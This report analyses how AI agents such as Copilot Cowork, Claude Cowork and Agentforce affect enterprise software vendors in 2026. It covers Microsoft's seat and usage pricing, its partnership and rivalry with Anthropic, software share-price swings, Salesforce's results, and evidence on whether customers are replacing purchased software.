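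Credits can also replace some of the income from lost seats. If a customer with 1,000 employees on E5 and Copilot cuts 200 of them, Microsoft loses 200 × $90 = $18,000 a month. The remaining 800 would each have to spend $22.50 a month on credits to make up for it, slightly more than three medium tasks at the maximum price. That seems achievable if agents have taken over the work of the people who left. But Microsoft probably earns a lower margin on credits than on Office seats.

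Cowork users need a Copilot licence, or seat, so Microsoft still earns $30 from an employee who runs no tasks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Amy Hood, its finance chief, have said that all the company's per-user businesses will eventually combine seats with usage charges, according to CXM's *Microsoft*, an article on the pricing of customer-service software. Nearly 60% of Microsoft's customers for that software already bought credits as well as seats.

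Chris Miller, chief revenue officer of Microsoft partner ATB Technologies, can imagine the licence disappearing. He told Millward that up to 80% of a customer's users might be wasting their licences, in which case paying only for use would be cheaper. If many customers agree, Microsoft will have to choose between protecting its licence fee and keeping those customers. For now Microsoft has the stronger position, because it owns the programs where the work is done.

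### Microsoft and Anthropic as partners and rivals

Microsoft invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, buys its models and competes with it for customers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to the companies' joint announcement. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure.

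The effect on each company depends on which product a customer uses.

| Customer's choice | Microsoft's income | Anthropic's income |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork with a Claude model | Copilot licence and credits | Payment from Microsoft for the model |
| Copilot Cowork with another company's model | Copilot licence and credits | None |
| Claude Cowork alongside Office | Office subscription, and cloud fees for any work done on Azure | Claude subscription or usage fees |

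Microsoft earns something in every case, but if the customer prefers Claude Cowork, it loses the Copilot income and the direct relationship with the user. Its investment in Anthropic is only a small hedge against that loss. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in March to $965 billion in a later funding round. If Microsoft had invested the full $5 billion at the March valuation, with no dilution since, it would have gained about $7.7 billion. By comparison, a 1% fall in the value of a $3 trillion company costs its shareholders $30 billion.

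Anthropic told Axios that it wanted to become the interface through which people use software, not to replace the software. That offers little reassurance to Microsoft, whose defence depends on remaining the interface. Axios concluded that Anthropic had "built the thing that scared everyone" but might not own it, because Microsoft was selling the same idea to the customers Anthropic wanted.

Microsoft's internal figures suggest that it still had a strong hold on Office users in November. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported that Anthropic's new push into business applications had rattled Microsoft's investors, but that data on Claude use inside Office programs painted "a less threatening picture, at least so far". The figures come from Microsoft, which has an interest in that conclusion. They also exclude people who have moved work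 out of Office altogether, and losing that work is the greater danger to Microsoft.

### How many customers pay for Copilot

In March, Microsoft said that paid Copilot seats had grown by more than 160% in a year and that daily use had risen tenfold. It also said that the number of customers with more than 35,000 seats had tripled and that 90% of the Fortune 500 used Copilot. The last figure is a poor measure of Copilot revenue, because a company counts as a user whether it has bought 50 seats or 50,000.

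On its January results call, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats and more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365, so only about 3% of those users had a paid Copilot licence. CXM reported that Copilot seats later passed 20 million, which would be about 4.4% of January's Microsoft 365 business seats. At the list price of $360 a year, 20 million seats would bring in $7.2 billion annually, or roughly 2% of Microsoft's revenue at its current rate, though discounts make the real amount smaller.

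Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Microsoft revamps Copilot—with Anthropic* that AI errors had slowed companies' adoption of Copilot while Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude competed strongly. Microsoft tried to reduce the errors in its research assistant by having Claude check drafts written by OpenAI's GPT.

Copilot Cowork spread quickly during its free preview, and by 16 June more than half of the Fortune 500 had used it. It matters more how many continued once they had to pay. In October, Nadella said the number of customers using credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft did not say how many customers that was, and because billing had begun only in June, the growth started from a low base.

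On the same call, Microsoft reported that daily Copilot users were up nearly 50% in the quarter and more than fivefold in a year. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had risen more than eightfold, and E7 had reached thousands of organisations and millions of seats. But Nadella declined to give the total number of paid Copilot seats, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Investors therefore cannot tell whether the share of Office users who pay for Copilot has grown much since the spring. Some E7 seats may belong to people who already had Copilot.

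Microsoft's partners say demand grows as customers learn how the bills work. Chris Regan of B&R Business Solutions said that the initial shock at usage pricing had subsided and that explaining it now brings his firm new income. John Snyder of Net Friends expected little trouble because his clients already pay for Azure based on usage. Both sell Microsoft products, so they probably see more of the customers who stay than the ones who leave. Hood expects office workers to adopt usage pricing more slowly than programmers did.

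### Microsoft's shares since the announcement

Microsoft's shares were slightly lower on the morning of the 9 March announcement, Axios reported, but a war in Iran and a jump in oil prices were weighing on the whole market. The small fall is therefore very little evidence of what investors thought of Copilot Cowork or E7.

Over the following months the shares fell further and then recovered completely. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*, describes a rally from lows in April, while Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft’s wild ride*, measures the recovery from late June. By Bishop's figures, Microsoft gained about $1.4 trillion in value between then and 14 October, which implies a rise of more than half from about $2.6 trillion.

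| Date in 2026 | Shares or market value |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Slightly lower in morning trading |
| Late June | About $2.6 trillion |
| 12 September | About 2% higher than at New Year |
| 14 October | Record share price, value just above $4 trillion |
| 28 October | 4–5% higher after the stock exchange closed |
| 11 November | Last reported price of $521.13 |

Azure was the main reason given for the recovery. Bishop writes that the shares rose faster after Microsoft reported 43% Azure growth. On 28 October, the company reported that quarterly Azure revenue had grown 48% to $33.2 billion. Capital spending was $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. The Azure growth and lower-than-forecast spending eased worries that had hurt the share price in January.

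Agents probably contribute to Azure's growth, since they need computing power no matter which company sells them. The share price may therefore reflect some optimism about agents, but that would not show that Copilot Cowork is a success. Azure's revenue in one quarter is more than four times what 20 million Copilot seats would bring in over a year.

The October results also give no sign that agents are shrinking Microsoft's older business. The company now reports Azure, Microsoft 365 and its other business products together in a segment called Agents and Infra, whose revenue rose 25% to $76.8 billion. Excluding Azure, revenue was about $43.6 billion. The growth rates for the segment and Azure imply about $39 billion a year earlier, so the rest of the segment grew by about 12%. That figure combines office software with server licences and support, so growth in one could offset a fall in another.

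The shares have since slipped from a close of $533.16 to $521.13. Wilder (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) Shares Down 2.3% Following Insider Selling*, linked the fall to share sales by company insiders, but trading was lighter than usual, and a 2% move can happen without any special cause.

### Whether the strategy will work

NPI thinks Microsoft is clearly moving toward usage billing. Microsoft keeps the per-user subscription for some uses of Copilot, but "the highest value agentic work sits on the consumption meter". This is good for shareholders because revenue can grow even if customers stop hiring. The Miami Herald considered usage billing more important to investors than the choice of models. For customers, usage billing means that the most useful part of Copilot has no fixed price.

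Nadella argues that usage billing can bring in new money, with "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". A sales department, for example, might pay for an agent from its own budget if the agent wins more contracts. But none of the four inputs to a Cowork bill measures value. A long task that produces a useless report can cost more than a short one that saves a contract, and the customer bears that risk. Intercom's charge of $0.99 for each resolved customer problem is much closer to Nadella's description.

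Nadella also said he wanted many business customers over a decade rather than "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". But Microsoft's backlog of cloud contracts already depended heavily on OpenAI, and Anthropic's $30 billion commitment adds a second large AI company. If customers adopt Cowork as slowly as Hood expects, Microsoft's results will depend for some time on selling computing power to the companies whose agents threaten its office software.

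## What company results and customer behaviour have shown since

Software vendors' revenue kept growing after Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March, but their share prices fell further in the spring and again in June. Prices rose steeply at the end of August, then fell back. By early December, Salesforce and ServiceNow were both trading below their closing prices on 3 February, the day software stocks plunged after Anthropic released its plugins.

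### The falls of spring and June

The S&P 500 Software & Services index fell more than 33% between its peak in late October 2025 and April 2026, according to *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. Good first-quarter results then lifted the index, but the recovery did not last.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and shares in Workday fell 3.1%. StockStory's *Workday, Procore Technologies, and Twilio Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) linked the fall to both the new models and fighting near the Strait of Hormuz, which raised fears of higher interest rates.

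The following week, shares in Accenture, the consulting and IT services company, fell nearly 20% in one day after it cut its growth forecast and said AI was reducing demand for traditional IT services. This was better evidence of disruption than anything in February because Accenture was describing its own business, although it mostly sells people's work rather than subscriptions.

Freelance marketplaces were losing business too. Malo and colleagues report that Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers in its latest quarter than a year earlier, and 15.5% less marketplace revenue. Its larger rival Upwork lost 4.1% of its active clients. Both marketplaces cover far more than software. Clients can stop hiring freelancers at any time, so revenue from labour would be expected to fall before subscription revenue.

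By 22 June Salesforce traded at around $152, about 43% below its New Year price. Workday was down 45.5%, compared with 33% in mid-February.

#### When the shares were lowest

Accounts of the recovery give different dates for the low. 卜's Wallstreetcn article *SaaS末日”幸存者数量惊人！AI冲击七个月后，大量软件公司正在强势复苏* dates the low of State Street's software fund to 23 February. 第一财经 measures the S&P index's fall to April, and StockStory reported that Salesforce was near its lowest price in a year on 22 June.

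The first two dates can both be right because State Street's fund, XSW, mostly reflects smaller companies, while the S&P index depends heavily on Microsoft, whose shares were still falling in the spring.

卜 writes that by late August Salesforce shares had risen 46% from their "February low". Their reported changes for the year suggest they were then at about $262, which would put the February low at about $180. The June price was well below that. The shares had risen about 72% since June, and shareholders had waited four months longer for the rise than the article implies.

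### The August rebound and what followed

On 26 August, Salesforce published its results for the quarter to July, and its shares rose 23% the next day, their largest one-day gain in six years. Okta, the login company, rose 29% that day, and CrowdStrike rose 20.5%. Atlassian reached its highest price since July 2025. XSW hit a record high and was up 9% for the year.

*Dömdes ut som dinosaurier* (Stenlund, 2026) reported revenue of $11.35 billion, only slightly above the forecast of $11.32 billion. The company also announced a wider partnership with Anthropic, raised its revenue forecast for the year, and said that growth without acquisitions would speed up slightly in the second half. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told reporters that a decent report had such a large effect because investors were coming to see the industry as more resilient than they had expected.

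Ader's explanation is plausible because prices could recover without much new revenue. In the earlier example, the company's value rises by 21% if investors who were certain it would shrink by 3% a year in the long run come to see an even chance that it will grow by 3% a year instead.

The recovery was first tested within two weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI promoted it for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and installing software. On 8 September, the first trading day after a holiday weekend, Salesforce and Intuit fell about 4% and ServiceNow about 5%, while the S&P 500 Software & Services index fell only 1.4%. An agent that updates customer records threatens Salesforce more directly than Anthropic's January plugins did, but the market reacted much less. Investors may have become harder to frighten, or they may already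 have expected an agent like this.

Software shares rose on 23 September while the rest of the technology sector fell (Moadel, 2026, *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides*). Interest rates do not explain the rise, because long-term US government bond yields were at their highest in nearly twenty years that day, and high yields usually hurt software shares.

#### The autumn decline

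Software stocks began falling again in October. Moadel (2026), in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread*, attributed falls of 4–5% at Salesforce, ServiceNow and Palantir on 16 October to doubts about who would pay for the AI build-out. The initial decline had little to do with agents replacing software.

ServiceNow's results on 28 October did more damage. The company beat revenue forecasts and raised its AI sales target, but its contracts were growing more slowly, and its shares fell 19% (Moadel, 2026, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*). Salesforce fell 6% and Workday 5% without any news of their own.

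On 17 November Salesforce fell another 9.45%, again without new figures. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) reported two explanations. A series of technology outages had made investors worry that software companies were especially vulnerable to misuse of AI, and fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock market listing. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic lowered software share prices that day simply by competing for investors' money. IGV fell 3.29%, according to Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged*. 每日经济新闻's *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026) reported that the fund was already at its lowest in more than three months early that day, so it had lost all its gains from the August rebound.

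Salesforce's next results, published on 2 December, beat forecasts, but its outlook disappointed investors. The shares opened about 11% lower the next morning and recovered to close down 4.93%, at $182.88, according to AktienCheck's *Kein Ende der Software-Sorgen* (2026). The table covers Salesforce through the year, and its prices for 3 February and August are estimates based on reported percentage changes.

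| Date in 2026 | Salesforce share price | Change since New Year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | about $197 | −26% |
| 22 June | about $152 | −43% |
| 26 August, before the results | about $213 | −20% |
| 27 August | about $262 | −2% |
| 17 November | $194.52 | −27% |
| 3 December | $182.88 | −31% |

ServiceNow closed at $87.61 on 20 November, down 42.8% for the year and about a fifth below its close on 3 February.

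### What Salesforce's results contain

Salesforce is one of the vendors most exposed to seat cuts, so if the fears of February were right, its financial results should be among the first to show the effect.

Salesforce's revenue grew 11% in the quarter to July. Without Informatica, a data management company it bought in November 2025, growth was 6.4%, 卜 reports. In the quarter to October, revenue grew 13% to $11.63 billion, including $470 million from Informatica, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without that $470 million, growth was 8–9%. The older business therefore grew faster in the autumn than in the summer, although newer acquisitions may account for a small part of the improvement.

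Salesforce's outlook is better than it looks. It forecast growth of only 8–10% for the quarter to January, down from 13%, but Informatica will add little to growth by then because it will also be in most of the previous year's figures. Growth would slow by roughly that much even if the underlying business kept growing at the same rate. Analysts knew this and had still hoped for more. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that they expected $12.34 billion, while Salesforce forecast $12.14–12.29 billion.

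#### Agentforce and the seats

Agentforce's annual recurring revenue reached $1.5 billion by July, 240% more than a year earlier. That is only about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year, but Agentforce matters more for growth. Its annual recurring revenue rose by roughly $1.06 billion in twelve months, equivalent to about $265 million of quarterly revenue, while Salesforce's total quarterly revenue rose by about $1.1 billion.

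| Source of growth, quarter to July | Added revenue | Points of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Informatica | about $470 million | 4.6 |
| Agentforce | about $265 million | 2.6 |
| Everything else | about $390 million | 3.8 |
| Total | about $1,125 million | 11.0 |

This estimate is rough because annual recurring revenue is measured at the end of a quarter and differs from the revenue booked during it. It suggests that revenue from Salesforce's established products grew by around 4%, including price rises. That is slow for a software company, but it is not the shrinkage that share prices implied in June. The estimate does not show whether customers bought Agentforce on top of their seats or cut seats to pay for it.

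Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts in December that seats were "durable" and that the company had lengthened its contracts in every segment. Longer contracts delay any cuts in seats, which makes his claim about durability harder to check. Contracted revenue due within twelve months was $33.6 billion in October, up 14%, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时* (2026), and almost unchanged from the $33.5 billion that Salesforce (2026) reported for July. Salesforce expects this growth to slow to 9% in January, again mostly without help from Informatica, while analysts had forecast 11%.

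Salesforce also counts the separate tasks that its agents and AI features complete, such as updating a record or handling a support case. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reported an October figure of 7.2 billion, up from 4 billion in an earlier period. The 4 billion is a restated figure, as Salesforce had reported 3.2 billion in August for the quarter to July. The like-for-like increase is 80%, while comparing 7.2 billion with the originally published 3.2 billion gives 125%. The task counts don't include what customers paid per task.

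#### Anthropic as a partner

The partnership announced in August includes Claudeforce, which puts Anthropic's technology into sales, support and marketing work on Salesforce. In December Salesforce added ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets users update their sales records by talking to ChatGPT. The company has a similar link to Microsoft's Copilot.

Salesforce has largely accepted that many people will work with its data without opening its software. Desiree Motamedi, its chief product marketing officer, said that a customer's existing permissions, workflows and controls still apply when the request comes from another company's AI. This is the system-of-record defence in practice. Because Salesforce connects to three competing assistants, none of them can easily control access to its customers. It is still uncertain whether Salesforce can charge enough for access to its data through these assistants.

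### Results at other vendors

Snowflake, a data platform that charges by usage, had the strongest figures. Its product revenue rose 37% to $1.49 billion in the quarter to July, and it raised its full-year forecast from $5.84 billion to $6.07 billion. More than 9,100 customer accounts used its coding agent, over 2,000 of them new that quarter. These results fit the expectation that platforms charging by usage would gain from agents.

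SAP's cloud revenue grew 22% in the second quarter, and more than 90% of its 50 largest deals included AI or data products. That share doesn't show how much customers paid for those products. Adobe began publishing the recurring revenue of its AI products, which passed $500 million in its second fiscal quarter. Its shares still fell about 49% in the year to 22 June and were cheaper relative to profit than at any time in more than a decade. Adobe's next report is due on 9 December.

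ServiceNow is trying to earn money from other companies' agents. Its Action Fabric gives those agents a single route to customers' data and workflows, and meters how often they use it. SAP and Salesforce are introducing similar charges. Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, argues that agents make systems like his more valuable. The slower growth in contracts reported in October shows that the new charges have not yet made up for whatever is slowing the old business, though it does not prove him wrong.

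### Why some shares recovered and others did not

Okta is the clearest winner, as its shares had more than doubled in 2026 before its December results, according to Ehsan's *Okta Stock Beat, Topped $5 Billion in Backlog, and Still Dropped 8%* (2026). Yet its revenue grew only 12% in the quarter to October, about as fast as Salesforce's. New products made up more than 30% of bookings, and the number of AI customers doubled within the quarter, according to 金融界's *Okta(OKTA.US)Q3电话会* (2026). After the results, the shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading because the profit forecast was slightly below expectations.

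Investors sold Okta's shares in February after the release of Claude Code Security, but they have since changed their minds about what agents mean for the company. An agent that works in a company's systems needs a login and permissions, as an employee does. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, told Alspach (2026), in *Okta Sees ‘Breakout Quarter’ With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push*, that demand for help with deploying agents securely was surging. William Blair analyst Jonathan Ho said in MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) that investors used to see security companies as "threatened" by AI and now see them as a "critical requirement for AI adoption".

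The split appeared again on 3 December. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, CrowdStrike and Fortinet all rose more than 10% at the open while Salesforce, ServiceNow and the design-software company Figma fell, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%* (2026).

The table compares share prices with the exposure expected from the five revenue channels. The dates differ, so the falls are only roughly comparable.

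| Company | Predicted exposure | Change since New Year | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Low, since agents also need logins | +86% (around 1 September) | Yes |
| monday.com | High, since customers can build simple project tools | −35% (around 1 September) | Yes |
| Salesforce | High, since it sells seats in sales and support | −31% (3 December) | Yes, but not in late August |
| ServiceNow | Medium, as a system that runs internal workflows | −43% (20 November) | Only partly |
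| Workday | Medium, as a core system whose use depends on headcount | −46% (22 June) | Only partly |
| Intuit | Low to medium, since tax rules demand accuracy | −48% (around 1 September) | No |

monday.com sells the sort of project board that came out as worth building in the earlier cost example. The sale of Airtable, whose product is in essence an enhanced spreadsheet, points the same way. Bending Spoons bought the company for $2.25 billion, against a valuation of $11.7 billion in 2021, although its revenue was growing by about 20% a year. Some of that loss reflects the very high valuations of 2021.

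Other cases fit badly. Intuit fell further than monday.com, even though few companies would want to write their own tax software. It may instead be vulnerable because many of its customers want a finished tax return and would not mind if an AI company supplied it. Atlassian sells teamwork software, like monday.com, but its shares recovered strongly in August. ServiceNow and Workday hold records that are difficult to move, but both lost more than monday.com.

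The channels therefore explain investors' reactions better at the extremes than for the large application vendors in between. Investors now reward companies whose products agents depend on, such as Okta and Snowflake, and punish those whose products customers could easily build themselves. They seem undecided about large application vendors. Salesforce's shares went from −43% to −2% and back down to −31% in less than six months.

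### Whether customers have started to build their own software

The October study by Malo and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out what customers are doing. They divide the threat into four steps, each of which could fail separately: agents must become capable, people must build more software with them, that software must compete with paid products, and customers must stop buying. For each step, they collected public data and stated in advance what evidence would count against it.

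| Step | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Yearly growth in new Python packages | 1% (December 2022 to January 2025) | 23% (since February 2025) |
| | Yearly growth in new Rust packages | 19% (same period) | 123% (since February 2025) |
| | Yearly growth in code uploads to GitHub | 15% (earlier average) | 80% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Competing | "Open source alternatives" per 100,000 new GitHub projects | 3.3 (2022) | 11.9 (latest twelve months) |
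| Buying | Packaged software's share of US software investment | 46.3% (2022) | 49.6% (2025) |
| | Share of software that companies write themselves | 14.0% (2022) | 13.3% (2025) |

The paper splits the data at February 2025 because an early version of Claude Code first appeared then. Building accelerated sharply around that date, though the timing alone cannot prove that agents caused it. If companies were replacing purchased software on a large scale, the figures in the last two rows should have moved the other way.

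However, those two rows could fail to show the beginning of the change that investors fear. The US government values software that companies write for themselves by what they pay their developers. If the same ten developers use agents to write three times as much, the official figure stays the same.

#### Twelve products and their imitators

To see whether new software competes with paid products, the researchers chose 12 products, including Photoshop, Notion, Trello and Grammarly, before searching for alternatives, so that they would not pick only products that had been successfully imitated. They found 1,211 candidates, of which 575 open-source projects passed an automated check of what they do. Only 45 passed a stricter rule that required the project to name the product it replaces. The 575 figure is an upper bound because part of the automated check relied on keywords.

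About a third of the 575 projects date from after February 2025. These include all six alternatives to Screen Studio, a narrow screen-recording tool, and four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf, a PDF service. This matches the prediction that simple tools would face competition first. But many of the new projects may not last. In a smaller sample, recent alternatives had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT.

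Commercial products also kept gaining users. Postman is a commercial tool for testing software interfaces. Its yearly installations through Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Installations of Bruno, a free competitor that is older than ChatGPT, grew from almost nothing to 54% of Postman's number. Both products can grow when more people write software.

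#### What customers say they do

Surveys give more direct evidence about the decision. Of the 13,338 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who build software for their own organisation, 77.3% wrote small scripts and 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which received 1,719 responses from organisations in 97 countries in May and June, 32% reported forgoing at least one purchase.

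The McKinsey result is the best evidence so far that agents affect software sales. But a company that skipped one $500 tool counts as much in the 32% as one that skipped a $5 million contract. Nobody checked whether the replacements worked or whether the companies still used them later. McKinsey also did not follow individual customers from building a tool to cancelling a subscription, so the result does not show how many paid products agents have replaced.

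### Misplaced or early

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Steven Tian and Stephen Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, argue that investors panicked and sold shares in companies that AI will help. They concede that the list of vulnerable software companies is long, but they count Salesforce, IBM and the travel company Booking among those that will benefit. In their view, AI models are becoming interchangeable, but the customer data that agents need is not. An agent that tries to close a sale has to look up the customer, record the conversation and store the contract somewhere, and large companies already do this in Salesforce.

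Salesforce's links to Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot support the argument, since they let customers change the model and keep their records. The claim that models are interchangeable is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's income. Its annualised revenue passed $65 billion at the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *The SaaS debt trap* (Messer, 2026). That is more than Salesforce expects to earn this year. Customers evidently pay a great deal for the model, though not necessarily with money they used to spend on software.

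Stephen Messer thinks the fears were justified and that vendors have made their position worse. He argues that when their valuations fell, the large SaaS companies borrowed record amounts and bought back shares while presenting this as an AI strategy. He calls Salesforce the most extreme case and expects a "debt-driven death loop" that ends with a cheap takeover like Airtable's.

Salesforce's accounts support part of this. It has been retiring about a tenth of its shares through a $25 billion buyback. In the quarter to October its net profit fell 2.5%, but profit per share rose 13% because there were about 14% fewer shares. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by a third to $1.5 billion. Salesforce also bought or agreed to buy three companies, Fin, Braze and Cresta, for a total of about $11.9 billion. In early November the rating agency S&P lowered Salesforce's credit rating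 from A+ to A, citing acquisitions and payments to shareholders. An A rating still indicates a strong borrower, so Salesforce is some way from a death loop.

Debt magnifies shareholders' gains if a vendor keeps its customers and their losses if agents take them. The company in the earlier valuation example lost 29% of its value when its long-run outlook worsened. If it also owed $600 million, the value of its shares would fall by 40%, from $1,647 million to $987 million. If its customers stay, any shares it bought back at a low price will have been a bargain.

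Malo and colleagues offer a more gradual version of the pessimistic case, in which each vendor loses a little at a time. A department that only needs to record, trim and share clips builds a tool for that and gives up its seats in a vendor's product, and another department does the same with file conversion. They project that by about September 2027, agents will complete half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person a month, and that agents will reach 80% of such tasks between September 2028 and August 2030. The trend could break, but so far it has underestimated progress. A forecast based only on models from before February 2025 would have been too low for all eight later leading models, by a median factor of 3.6. However, the projection is based on test tasks and doesn't cover the work of maintaining a tool once it is built.

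#### Observations that would separate the two readings

Share prices cannot settle the matter, because they have risen and fallen sharply this year on small changes in the outlook. Customers' decisions and vendors' accounts would be better evidence. Malo and colleagues propose the second and third tests in the table.

| Observation | If the panic was misplaced | If it was early |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing customers at renewal, without acquisitions | Holds steady or grows | Shrinks, first for simple tools and per-seat products |
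| In-house developers who say they are replacing paid vendors | Still near 18.6% in 2028 | Clearly higher in 2028 |
| Seats, prices and revenue at exposed vendors by 2031 | Similar to those at less exposed vendors | Weaker than at less exposed vendors |
| Revenue from vendors' own agents | Comes on top of seats | Replaces seats, probably at a lower margin |
| Vendors' cash flow | Covers acquisitions and debt | Falls while debt stays high |

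Malo and colleagues accept that the strong form of their warning is wrong if agents keep improving but replacement stays flat through these dates. They treat the near-disappearance of paid application software by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis, not a forecast.

Salesforce's results for the quarter to January will soon provide the first clearer test. Informatica will be in most of the previous year's figures too, so the headline growth rate will better reflect growth in the rest of the business. Evidence on seats will take longer, because a customer that signed a three-year contract in 2026 cannot drop its seats until 2029, however good the agents become.
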